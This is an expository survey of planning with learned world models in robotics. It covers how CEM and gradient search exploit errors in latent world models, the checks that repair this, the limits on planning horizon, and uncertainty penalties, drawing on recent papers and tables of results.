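Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested CEM with published world models that predict compact image features, or *latent states*, instead of images. One of these, DINO-WM, uses features from a pretrained image encoder. CEM sampled 300 sequences of 25 actions, refit its distribution to the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and repeated this for 30 iterations. After each iteration, the researchers executed the current plan, the mean of the distribution, always from the same initial state and without replanning.

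On 148 Wall problems, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and then fell to 39% after 30. A separate run of 60 iterations ended at 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout the 30 iterations, while the true cost rose after the eleventh. Success with another model, LeWM, fell much less from its peak, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, a navigation task like Wall.

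Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when executed. To measure a planner's *adversarial rate*, they take the problems that its plan solved at one or more iterations and compute the share that its final plan fails. For 122 of the 148 Wall problems, at least one of CEM's 30 plans succeeded. The final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

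The 52% rate is larger than the decline from the peak because the plans start solving some problems and stop solving others as the search proceeds. No single stopping point suits all of those 122 problems, and even the best iteration solved only about 83 of them. The rate therefore doesn't mean that stopping earlier would have saved half of the solved problems.

The researchers measured the rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Besides CEM, they tested *model predictive path integral* control (MPPI), which also samples plans but weights them by predicted cost instead of keeping only the best few. The third world model, JEPA-WM, comes from *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan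 had solved. In the other six, the rate was between 0% and 8%. It was 0% for DINO-WM with CEM on PointMaze, the task on which Agrawal and colleagues had found no gap for CEM. Their result appears to be right for that task, but it doesn't carry over to others.

The two highest adversarial rates, 68% for MPPI and 52% for CEM, both come from DINO-WM on Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced these failures to a fault in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned this mismatch, so it predicts only half the true change in the agent's position, and the planner exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large. The model's validation loss looked normal because the validation data had the same fault. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, CEM succeeded 82% of the time and its adversarial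 rate fell to 5%.

The most dramatic result therefore depends on mislabelled data, but the effect also occurs on Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target. There, LeWM with CEM failed on 47% of the problems it had previously solved.

### Why the bad plans are hard to spot

The plans on Wall used oversized actions, so one remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range in the training data. Clipping lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. On TwoRoom, clipping nearly eliminated the lost problems but lowered success from 77% to 70%.

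Another remedy is to reject a plan if its predicted states look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested how well such novelty scores separate failing plans from successful ones on problems that CEM had already solved. The distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data had an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, no better than chance. The best novelty score reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The predicted cost was little better than chance, at 0.51 and 0.55.

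These scores fail because the search has already selected for predicted states close to the goal image, and the goal image looks like the training data. The rim that merges with the fingers is a visible artefact, but here the model predicts an ordinary scene that doesn't occur. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

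### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues repair the planner without changing the world model. Like the consistency check in WISE, their method tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted states:

1. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts a latent state after every block of five actions.
2. A small inverse dynamics network reads each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them.
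3. The system compares this estimate with the sum of the planned actions. The average squared difference is the residual $r(a)$.
4. The planner adds the residual to the predicted cost and selects candidates by the total.

With $g$ as the inverse dynamics network, $\hat z_t$ as the predicted states, $s(a_t)$ as the sum of the actions in block $t$ and $H$ as the number of blocks, the residual is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2$$

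and the new cost is

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost. The ratio of standard deviations puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The network estimates the sum of the actions because two states don't reveal the individual actions. Moving 3 cm right and 1 cm left ends in the same place as moving 1 cm right twice. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variance in the sums, but a version that predicted each action did no better than guessing the average. Comparing individual actions, as the earlier method ACID does, raised success on Wall to 64%, and comparing sums raised it to 76%.

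The check doesn't have to recognise every failing plan. If the model gives a bad plan a score of 1 and a good plan a score of 3, where lower is better, the planner chooses the good plan once the bad plan's penalty exceeds the good plan's by more than 2. This is an easier requirement than the one for novelty scores, because penalties only have to be comparable between plans for the same problem.

The table shows success without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate comes from its average plan, while the success figures come from a sampled plan.

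| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
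| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

All seven planners with high rates improved, and five of the six with low rates did no better, so it makes sense to measure the rate before adding the check. Measuring it requires a simulator that can execute each iteration's plan from the same start. Reacher improved by only four points, probably because its actions are joint torques, whose effects aren't simply additive.

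The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. On Wall, the success rate was 76% with the check, 61% when penalising disagreement among five predictors, and 56% when stopping CEM at its best iteration. But the inverse dynamics network is also a learned model, so a longer search may exploit its errors. With 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall, although it rose slightly on Cube.

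Frequent replanning hides much of the problem, so a benchmark that reports only success with replanning can make a single CEM search look more robust than it is. The standard procedure for DINO-WM on Wall stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans deteriorate, and then plans again from the new state. After two plans, CEM had solved 88% of the problems alone and 89% with the check. On Cube, the check still helped with replanning, raising success from 70% to 81%.

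### Comparing plans and improving them

Tian and colleagues executed 50 of CEM's candidate plans on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between plans carried over to their true costs, but at iteration 20 only 44% did. As the search removes obviously bad plans, the remaining ones become more alike, which strengthens the optimizer's curse.

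Liu and colleagues found a similar decline with gradient search. They used a frozen world model with three levels on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The upper levels choose intermediate goals and the lowest chooses motor commands. From each of 720 saved states, they executed the current plan after different numbers of gradient steps and measured how far the result was from the intermediate goal. The average error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the overestimation nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

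They then tested whether the same model could rank plans that did not come from gradient search. At each of 300 saved states, they took eight candidates from each of three sources: gradient search, recorded actions from similar states in the training data, and a network that proposes actions for the current state and goal. They used same-state branching to find out what each candidate would really do.

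| Source of candidates | Rank correlation | Picks the best of eight | True error of the chosen plan | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight candidates 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking was useless on the outputs of gradient search. The ranking was informative but far from reliable on the other two sources.

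The decomposition of the gradient explains much of the difference. An error that is the same for every candidate cancels when the model compares them, and unselected candidates may have small or similar errors. Gradient search follows changes in the error as the action varies, so it produces plans with large errors. Each of the eight candidates also had the lowest predicted cost among plans from 100 starting points. Plans selected this strictly may differ little in true quality, which would weaken the correlation even if the errors were modest.

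A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice. The model ranked recorded actions more accurately than other candidates, but its choices among them had the largest true error because most recorded actions weren't aimed at the current goal. Gradient search gave better choices, even though the model ranked its final candidates no better than chance. The correlation also covers all candidates, while CEM uses only those with the lowest predicted cost. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore also examines how much the tenth of candidates predicted to be best overlaps with the tenth that is actually best.

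### A planner that searches less

Liu and colleagues built CriticJEPA to use the world model mainly for comparison. At each level of the hierarchy, it works as follows:

1. A proposal network generates a set of action sequences from the current state and goal. It learned from the world model's own training recordings, treating the state that the robot really reached as the goal.
2. In one version of the planner, every proposal then gets five gradient steps. A penalty on the squared distance from the original proposal keeps the changes small.
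3. The frozen world model predicts the outcome of each sequence, and the planner selects the one with the lowest predicted cost, leaving out the distance penalty.
4. An upper level passes the first predicted state of its chosen plan down as the next intermediate goal. The lowest level executes its plan, and the system replans.

The table gives average success on AntMaze over three separately trained world models. The researchers generated the new tasks after developing the method. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

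| Planner | Official tasks | New tasks | Computation per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 90 steps | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 TFLOPs |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 TFLOPs |
| Comparison, no gradient steps | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 TFLOPs |
| Comparison after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 TFLOPs |

The proposal network alone did much worse than gradient search, so most of the gain on this task came from comparing its proposals. The short refinement added another ten points on the official tasks, even with fewer proposals. This fits the finding that early gradient steps improve the real outcome. In a test of different refinement lengths, two steps gave 94.7% success and twenty gave 90.7%. With 150 episodes per setting, that difference could be due to chance, but longer refinement brought no visible benefit.

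The contributions of comparison and refinement differ between tasks. On two versions of Cube, a single proposal succeeded every time, so comparison could not improve the result, while gradient search succeeded less than half the time. In one of these versions, the success rate of the planner with refinement and fewer proposals dropped to 92%. On PushT with a two-level model, success was 43.3% with gradient search, 52.0% with comparison alone and 57.3% with refinement.

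CriticJEPA depends on a source of good proposals, and on Cube that source accounted for all of its performance, so the paper doesn't show that comparing plans is always enough. The AntMaze results do show that a world model, with its weights unchanged, can support better control than a long search achieves with it.

### When exploitation is possible in principle

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a world model can be imperfect and still safe to optimise against. It defines exploitation by a reversed preference between two policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its expected reward in the world model $T'$, with later rewards discounted. The pair $T, T'$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

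$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

so that $\pi$ is better in reality but $\pi'$ is better according to the model. In the cup example, if the policies differ only in the grasp, the handle grasp and the rim pinch form such a pair.

The main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable when three conditions hold. First, the set of available policies contains at least one policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. Second, neither the real environment nor the model gives every policy the same value. Third, the environment and the model do not rank all policies in the same order. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions.

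Under the third condition, the two orders differ somewhere. The theorem shows that they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite ways, which rules out the harmless case where they differ only in ties, with two policies equal in reality but not in the model. If some small change to a policy improves its real value and lowers its predicted value, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the gradients of the two values point in the same direction wherever neither is zero. The proof shows that the two orders are then identical, which contradicts the third condition.

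The result also holds if we consider only policies close to the best one, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed list of policies, so such a list may contain no reversed pair. But the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this for imperfect models, whereas comparable results for imperfect reward functions do include one.

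A search can succeed even when the model reverses the order of two policies. If both policies are poor, a planner that returns the policy with the highest predicted value may never select either. If both are truly close to the best, choosing the worse one loses little value. The theorem doesn't specify how large the reversal is or how likely CEM or gradient search is to reach it. In PointMaze, CEM's final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved, even though DINO-WM models that environment imperfectly.

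To exclude small reversals, the paper counts a pair of policies only if both the real environment and the model prefer their favourite by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. It then derives a *safe horizon*, the longest planning horizon at which no such pair can exist:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. It is 0 if the two distributions always agree and 1 if they don't overlap at all for some state and action.

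With $\delta = 0.01$ and a margin of one unit of reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires $\delta = 0.0001$, an error a hundred times smaller, because the horizon grows roughly with $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Beyond the safe horizon, some models with that error can produce a reversal larger than the margin, though not every model will.

The formula has little practical use for the world models in these experiments. It depends on the worst error for any action in any state, so a single badly predicted untried action can bring $\delta$ close to 1 and shrink the safe horizon to $1+\varepsilon$ steps. Total variation also doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. If a world model predicts one definite next state and places the cup a millimetre from where it ends up, the two distributions don't overlap and $\delta$ is 1.

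## What planning with world models has achieved, and how far ahead it works

Several planners have succeeded with imperfect world models. The early successes came in games and simulations, where an agent can practise easily and correct its model as it learns. A robot that plans with a model trained once on recorded data can do neither, and there is less evidence that such planning works.

### Learning by trial and error in simulation

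*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS. At each time step, PETS uses CEM to search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, then executes only the first action. After each trial, it retrains its world model on all the data collected so far. The model consists of five networks that each predict a probability distribution over next states. On four simulated tasks, including Cartpole and Half-cheetah, PETS took fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a world model. On Half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO.

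Retraining the model on the planner's own behaviour counteracts model exploitation. If the planner chooses an action because the model overrates it, the trial produces data on the real outcome, and the next version of the model learns from it. In a simulator, a failed trial uses only computation. PETS also had the exact state of the simulation and a known reward function, whereas a robot with a camera has neither.

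Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, removed these two advantages. Their agent, PlaNet, learns from camera images and rewards. It compresses the images into latent states and predicts future states and rewards from them, so CEM can compare thousands of action sequences without generating images. On six simulated control tasks, PlaNet outperformed A3C, which learns without a world model, using about 1/200 as much interaction on average. It still collects new episodes with its own planner. Because alternating between collecting data and training takes a long time, Chevalier-Boisvert, Alain and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-PlaNet*, ran the two in parallel. They got better performance in the same time, both in simulation and on a real robot.

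PlaNet adds up the predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores everything after them. MuZero and TD-MPC2 also estimate what comes later. In simplified form, they score a sequence of *H* actions as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t + \gamma^{H}\,V(\hat s_H)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step *t* and $V(\hat s_H)$ is a learned estimate of all the reward that will follow the last predicted state. With a good $V$, a short rollout can take account of a reward that arrives long afterwards, such as a win many moves after the sacrifice of a chess piece. MuZero plays games such as chess and Go. Zidan and colleagues credit it with superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules, achieved with a model that predicts only what planning requires. TD-MPC2 applies the approach to simulated control tasks and uses rewards to shape its latent states.

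### Planning towards a goal image

A model trained on the rewards of one task doesn't readily transfer to another. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a world model on recorded episodes without rewards. CEM then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image in feature space, and this distance replaces both the reward and the learned value.

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with three earlier world models, all trained on the same recordings without rewards. Each figure comes from 50 simulated problems:

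| World model | Maze | Wall | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The DINO-WM paper attributes TD-MPC2's failure to the missing rewards, so the comparison tests TD-MPC2 outside its intended use. DINO-WM's advantage was largest on PushT, where the agent has to push a block accurately.

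The conditions favoured planning in other ways. Every PushT goal was reachable within 25 steps, and DINO-WM predicts five steps at a time, so the goal was about five predictions away. The training data consisted of 18,500 noisy replays of expert episodes. With only 1,000 episodes, success was 48%, and with 200 it was 8%. With a model trained on four block shapes, success on two new shapes was 34%. Replanning raised success on Wall from 74% to 96%, although a longer search on that task can lose good plans, as the experiments on model exploitation showed.

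*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a similar planner on real robots. Its world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, combines a frozen video encoder with a predictor trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings, including failures. The planner uses CEM to sample 800 actions and refine them ten times, and it plans only one step ahead. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds. The planner limits each movement to about 13 cm because larger actions are rare in the training data.

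The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to the training data. They compared it with Octo, the robot policy that V-GPS also used, after fine-tuning Octo on the same dataset. Each figure below comes from 20 trials, except those for reaching.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
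| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These figures are rough, since picking up and placing a cup succeeded more often than grasping it alone, even though the full task includes grasping. In one laboratory, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Planning with it took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

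The researchers divided picking and placing into stages for the planner by giving it three images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner pursued these for four, ten and four steps respectively. The researchers say that without the intermediate images, the task would require planning over a longer horizon, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

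### A more accurate model can plan worse

Developers usually train a world model to predict recorded transitions, but a planner uses it to find actions with high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write these as two separate optimisation problems:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i}\log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

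The left-hand expression adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, and the right-hand one chooses actions. The training objective does not depend on which predictions matter for the task, which Lambert and colleagues call *objective mismatch*.

For example, suppose a robot is picking up a cup, and one model misplaces the gripper by 1 cm at every step. Another model is off by 4 cm during the grasp, which takes up one step in 50, and exact the rest of the time. The second model has the lower mean squared error (0.32 cm² compared with 1 cm²). But if the fingers have 2 cm of clearance, a planner using the second model misses the cup, while the first model is accurate enough to grasp it.

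Lambert and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with control reward for 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 of Half-cheetah. Models that predicted expert episodes better tended to yield more reward, but this trend broke down on data covering more of the possible states. The researchers then changed only the last layer of one Cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood of the validation data slightly improved. This shows that validation likelihood can miss a large drop in reward. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers made the change deliberately.

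In DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues also built world models on other image encoders and measured how much the predicted images differed from the real ones. On Wall, the model built on ResNet had an error of 0.002 and solved 12% of the problems, but the one built on R3M had four times the error and solved 34%. The planner compares features instead of images, so features that reproduce the scene well can still give a poor measure of distance to the goal.

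Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, add that an agent may exploit an accurate model's rare errors, or act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation highly nuanced. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the concern to models of human behaviour used in robot training. A model with no errors would remove this problem, but planning with it could still fail.

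### How far ahead the ranking works

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, published in September 2026, distinguishes two lengths. The *rollout length* K is how many control steps the model predicts for each candidate. The *target distance* L is how many steps ahead the target lies in an expert demonstration. With K = 5 and L = 20, the planner predicts five steps and measures how close they come to the state twenty steps ahead in the demonstration.

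The researchers tested world models built on five frozen image and video encoders. Their tasks come from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm, and each control step consists of two robot commands. The test works as follows:

1. They take a state from a successful demonstration and the actions that the expert performed next.
2. They generate 100 random action sequences of the same length.
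3. The world model predicts K steps for each sequence.
4. Each sequence gets a score, the smallest distance between any predicted state and the target.
5. The *expert percentile* is the percentage of random sequences that come closer to the target than the expert's.

With $\hat z_{t+k}(a)$ as the predicted features after *k* steps and $z_{t+L}$ as the features of the target, the score is

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1\le k\le K}\big[1-\cos(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\,z_{t+L})\big]$$

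An expert percentile of 0 means the expert's actions beat every random sequence, and a percentile of 50 is chance level. The researchers define the *plannable range* as the largest tested L at which the average percentile is at most 10. The table gives averages over four door and drawer tasks for the world model built on V-JEPA 2.1.

| Rollout length | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
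|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With five-step rollouts, the plannable range was five or ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needs between 16 and 53 steps to complete each of the sixteen tasks in the main evaluation, and typically about 33. The researchers tested no distance between ten and twenty steps, so a range of ten means the limit is somewhere between ten and twenty. The limit also varies by task, and six tasks still passed at twenty steps when each was counted separately.

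In a test on recordings of a real robot, scoring actions worked for targets at most five frames, or one second, ahead. The test used 2,958 episodes, but it only compared recorded actions with random ones and did not run the robot. V-JEPA 2-AC tended to score the recorded actions above the random ones for targets one frame ahead, but was close to chance at ten frames.

Random sequences are easy to beat, so even a percentile of 0 doesn't show that a model can choose between similar candidates. The researchers also replaced the random sequences with slightly altered copies of the expert's actions. With twenty-step rollouts and a target twenty steps ahead, the percentile rose from 0 to 12 for moderate changes and to 25 for smaller ones, and candidates in best-of-N selection often differ by as little as this.

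Making the predictor 81 times larger, up to 305 million parameters, improved its predictions but left the planning range at ten steps. Training on five-step rollouts instead of one-step rollouts extended the range from five steps to ten, but training on twenty-step rollouts didn't extend it further. Replacing the cosine distance with squared Euclidean distance didn't extend the range for any encoder and shortened it for one. Only longer rollouts during planning extended the range beyond ten steps.

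### The same failure with perfect predictions

The researchers then replaced the world model with the simulator itself. The planner tried each candidate for five steps from the same state and scored it by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The targets came from an expert demonstration of the same episode and moved forward with the robot. Success was 92% with targets five steps ahead and 41% at twenty steps. The learned world model reached 40% at twenty steps.

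Prediction errors can't explain the drop in the simulator's results. A larger search is also unlikely to fix the problem. On three tasks where the learned model's planner always failed, searching ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 episodes. The likely cause is therefore the distance score, which is a poor guide when the rollout ends far short of the target.

Better predictions can still help once the rollout is long enough. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the rollout from five steps to twenty raised the success rate from 17% to 29% with the learned model and from 4% to 46% with the exact simulator. With the longer rollouts, both planners compared fewer candidates to keep the computation equal. Prediction errors may explain some of the difference between the two gains, but the planners also measured distance differently.

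### When the right action moves away from the goal

Suppose a cup has to move 30 cm to the right. The hand is already 20 cm to the right of the cup, so it has to go back before it can carry the cup to its destination. It moves 4 cm per step, and the planner predicts five steps. In the goal image, both the hand and the cup are at the 30 cm mark. The distance score is

$$d = \sqrt{(30-\text{hand})^2 + (30-\text{cup})^2}$$

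| Candidate | Hand after five steps | Cup after five steps | Distance to goal image | Hand movement still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 20 cm | 0 cm | 31.6 | 50 cm |
| Move to the destination without the cup | 30 cm | 0 cm | 30.0 | 60 cm |
| Go back to the cup | 0 cm | 0 cm | 42.4 | 30 cm |

The empty-handed move gets the best distance score, so the planner chooses it. If each move is scored by its closest predicted state instead of its last, as the researchers do, going back to the cup scores 33.1, still the worst of the three. Ignoring the time needed to close the fingers, a 13-step rollout is long enough to fetch the cup and bring it to the destination, so the correct plan reaches a distance of zero. A subgoal showing the hand at the cup also works, because going back then scores zero after five steps.

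Detours like this one explain only part of the failure, since the distance to the target fell almost steadily along the expert demonstrations. When the target is far away, five steps change the distance so little that good and bad candidates get nearly the same score. With the target five steps ahead, the best random candidate was on average 40% closer than the mean candidate, but with the target twenty steps ahead, it was only 7% closer. On one task, closing a drawer, the ranking at twenty steps was worse than chance, with about three quarters of the random sequences scoring better than the expert's.

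A progress score could solve the detour problem by measuring how much of the task remains, as in the right-hand column of the table, which ranks going back to the cup first. PRIME's labels also measure the remaining movement, and the learned value in MuZero and TD-MPC2 similarly accounts for what happens after the rollout ends. Cosmos Policy's planning mode also assigns a value to the predicted future instead of measuring its distance from a goal image. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* did not test systems like TD-MPC2, so its five-to-ten-step range may not apply to them.

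To be useful here, the progress score has to rate a hand at the cup above an empty hand at the destination, even though the empty hand looks more like the finished task. Successful demonstrations contain the first scene but probably not the second, so the predictor has to extrapolate, and CEM will search for scenes that the predictor overrates. The predictor also has to detect differences that arise within a few steps. The researchers tried scoring functions learned from demonstrations, but these controlled the robot no better than cosine distance did. Scorers trained on failures might do better, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would.

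### Longer rollouts, replanning and subgoals

The V-JEPA 2.1 world model then controlled the simulated robot in 320 episodes, 20 for each of the sixteen tasks. The target was either an image of the completed task or a series of subgoals from a demonstration. In *pure imagination*, the planner receives only the first observation and then continues from its own predictions.

| Planning method | Target | Success |
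|---|---|---|
| Pure imagination, 5-step rollouts | Final image | 23% |
| Replanning, 5-step rollouts | Final image | 30% |
| Replanning, 30-step rollouts, same computation | Final image | 47% |
| Replanning, 30-step rollouts, six times the computation | Final image | 52% |
| Replanning, 5-step rollouts | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

With five-step rollouts, replanning at every step added only seven percentage points, because a new observation corrects the robot's current state but doesn't bring the target any closer. With thirty-step rollouts and the larger computation budget, replanning added 16 points, from 36% to 52%. Thirty-step rollouts still gave much better results than five-step ones when they were limited to 17 candidates instead of 100 to keep the computation equal.

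The final image came from an expert's run of the same episode, so it showed exactly where the objects should end up. A user would be more likely to have an image from another occasion. With an image from a run that started with different object positions, success was 25% with five-step rollouts and 32% with thirty-step rollouts, which used six times the computation. The longer rollouts did better on seven tasks and worse on five. The rise from 30% to 47% therefore depends partly on having a goal image that matches the scene.

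The largest gain came from nearby subgoals, but they weren't enough alone. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of subgoals, trained predictors succeeded in 76% of episodes and an untrained one in only 0.8%.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

Within its reliable range, the world model can also choose among actions a policy proposes. In the final experiment, a fine-tuned π0 sampled eight action chunks at each control step. The world model predicted the outcome of each chunk over five control steps, and the robot began executing the chunk whose predicted outcome was closest to a subgoal five steps ahead. Success rose from 65% to 77% over the 320 episodes, and no task got worse. A control condition that executed the start of a single sampled chunk, equivalent to choosing at random, reached 64%.

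Of the 39 additional successes, 35 came from four tasks used to train both the policy and the world model (assembling parts, turning a dial, picking and placing, and reaching). On the three held-out tasks, successes rose only from two to four out of 60. Scoring the proposals with the exact simulator instead of the world model gave five successes on those tasks, so better predictions would have helped little because the policy rarely proposed a useful action.

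The policy's proposals also limited selection on four variants of the training tasks. Selection raised success from 25% to 49%, while CEM reached 99% with the same world model and subgoals because it could search beyond those proposals. On four tasks with new objects or movements, selection reached only 6% and CEM 10%.

The subgoals gave the system information that π0 alone didn't have. Before each test episode, a scripted expert completed the task from the same starting positions. At each control step, the system found the frame of that demonstration most similar to the current state and used the frame five steps later as the subgoal. The system therefore had a solution to each episode before it started, and replaying the expert's commands in the simulator would probably have succeeded without any world model.

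Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from the demonstration. The learned predictions were still necessary, since an untrained predictor with the same subgoals and candidates did worse than the policy alone. But the experiment doesn't show that the system could improve π0 on a task without a demonstration, and the researchers leave open how a robot could get such subgoals. CriticJEPA generates its own subgoals, but the evidence for it comes from simulated tasks.

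## Ways to keep unreliable scores from deciding

Best-of-N selection and planning always select a candidate, even when the scores are worthless. Developers can guard against this by lowering the scores of uncertain actions, restricting which actions compete, checking whether a predicted future is believable, or retraining the models on their own mistakes. They can also design the system not to act on the scores at all. Most of these safeguards prevent some bad choices but also reject some good ones.

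### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

One common safeguard trains several models from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If $\bar s(a)$ is the average of their scores for an action $a$ and $\hat\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation, the system ranks actions by

$$b(a) = \bar s(a) - k\,\hat\sigma(a)$$

where a larger $k$ makes it more cautious.

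PETS already planned with an ensemble, but it averaged the predicted rewards, which reduces the effect of one network's mistake without penalising disagreement. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 that train policies on recorded data alone, added a penalty. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the world model's estimated uncertainty from every predicted reward. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a low reward once the networks' predictions differ by more than a set amount, so the policy learns to stay where the predictions agree.

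In the earlier example with 160 candidates, the scorer's errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 140 familiar actions and 0.15 on the 20 untried ones, each of which would set the task back by 0.05. If the system knows both standard deviations and uses $k=1$, the best familiar action scores about 0.066 after the penalty. To beat it, an untried action must be overestimated by at least 0.266, or 1.8 standard deviations. Each untried action has only a 4% chance of this, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is overestimated by that much is a little over half.

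| Penalty | Chance that an untried action wins |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| $k=1$ | 54% |
| $k=2$ | 7% |
| $k=2$, with both standard deviations underestimated 2.8 times | 74% |

The last row uses the largest understatement Bakshi and Bose found with their five scorers, and at that level most of the protection is gone.

The penalty also makes good unfamiliar actions less likely to be chosen. Suppose another untried action is a recovery that would actually gain 0.20, with the same uncertainty as the others. It would outscore the best familiar action about 80% of the time without a penalty, but only 15% of the time with $k=2$.

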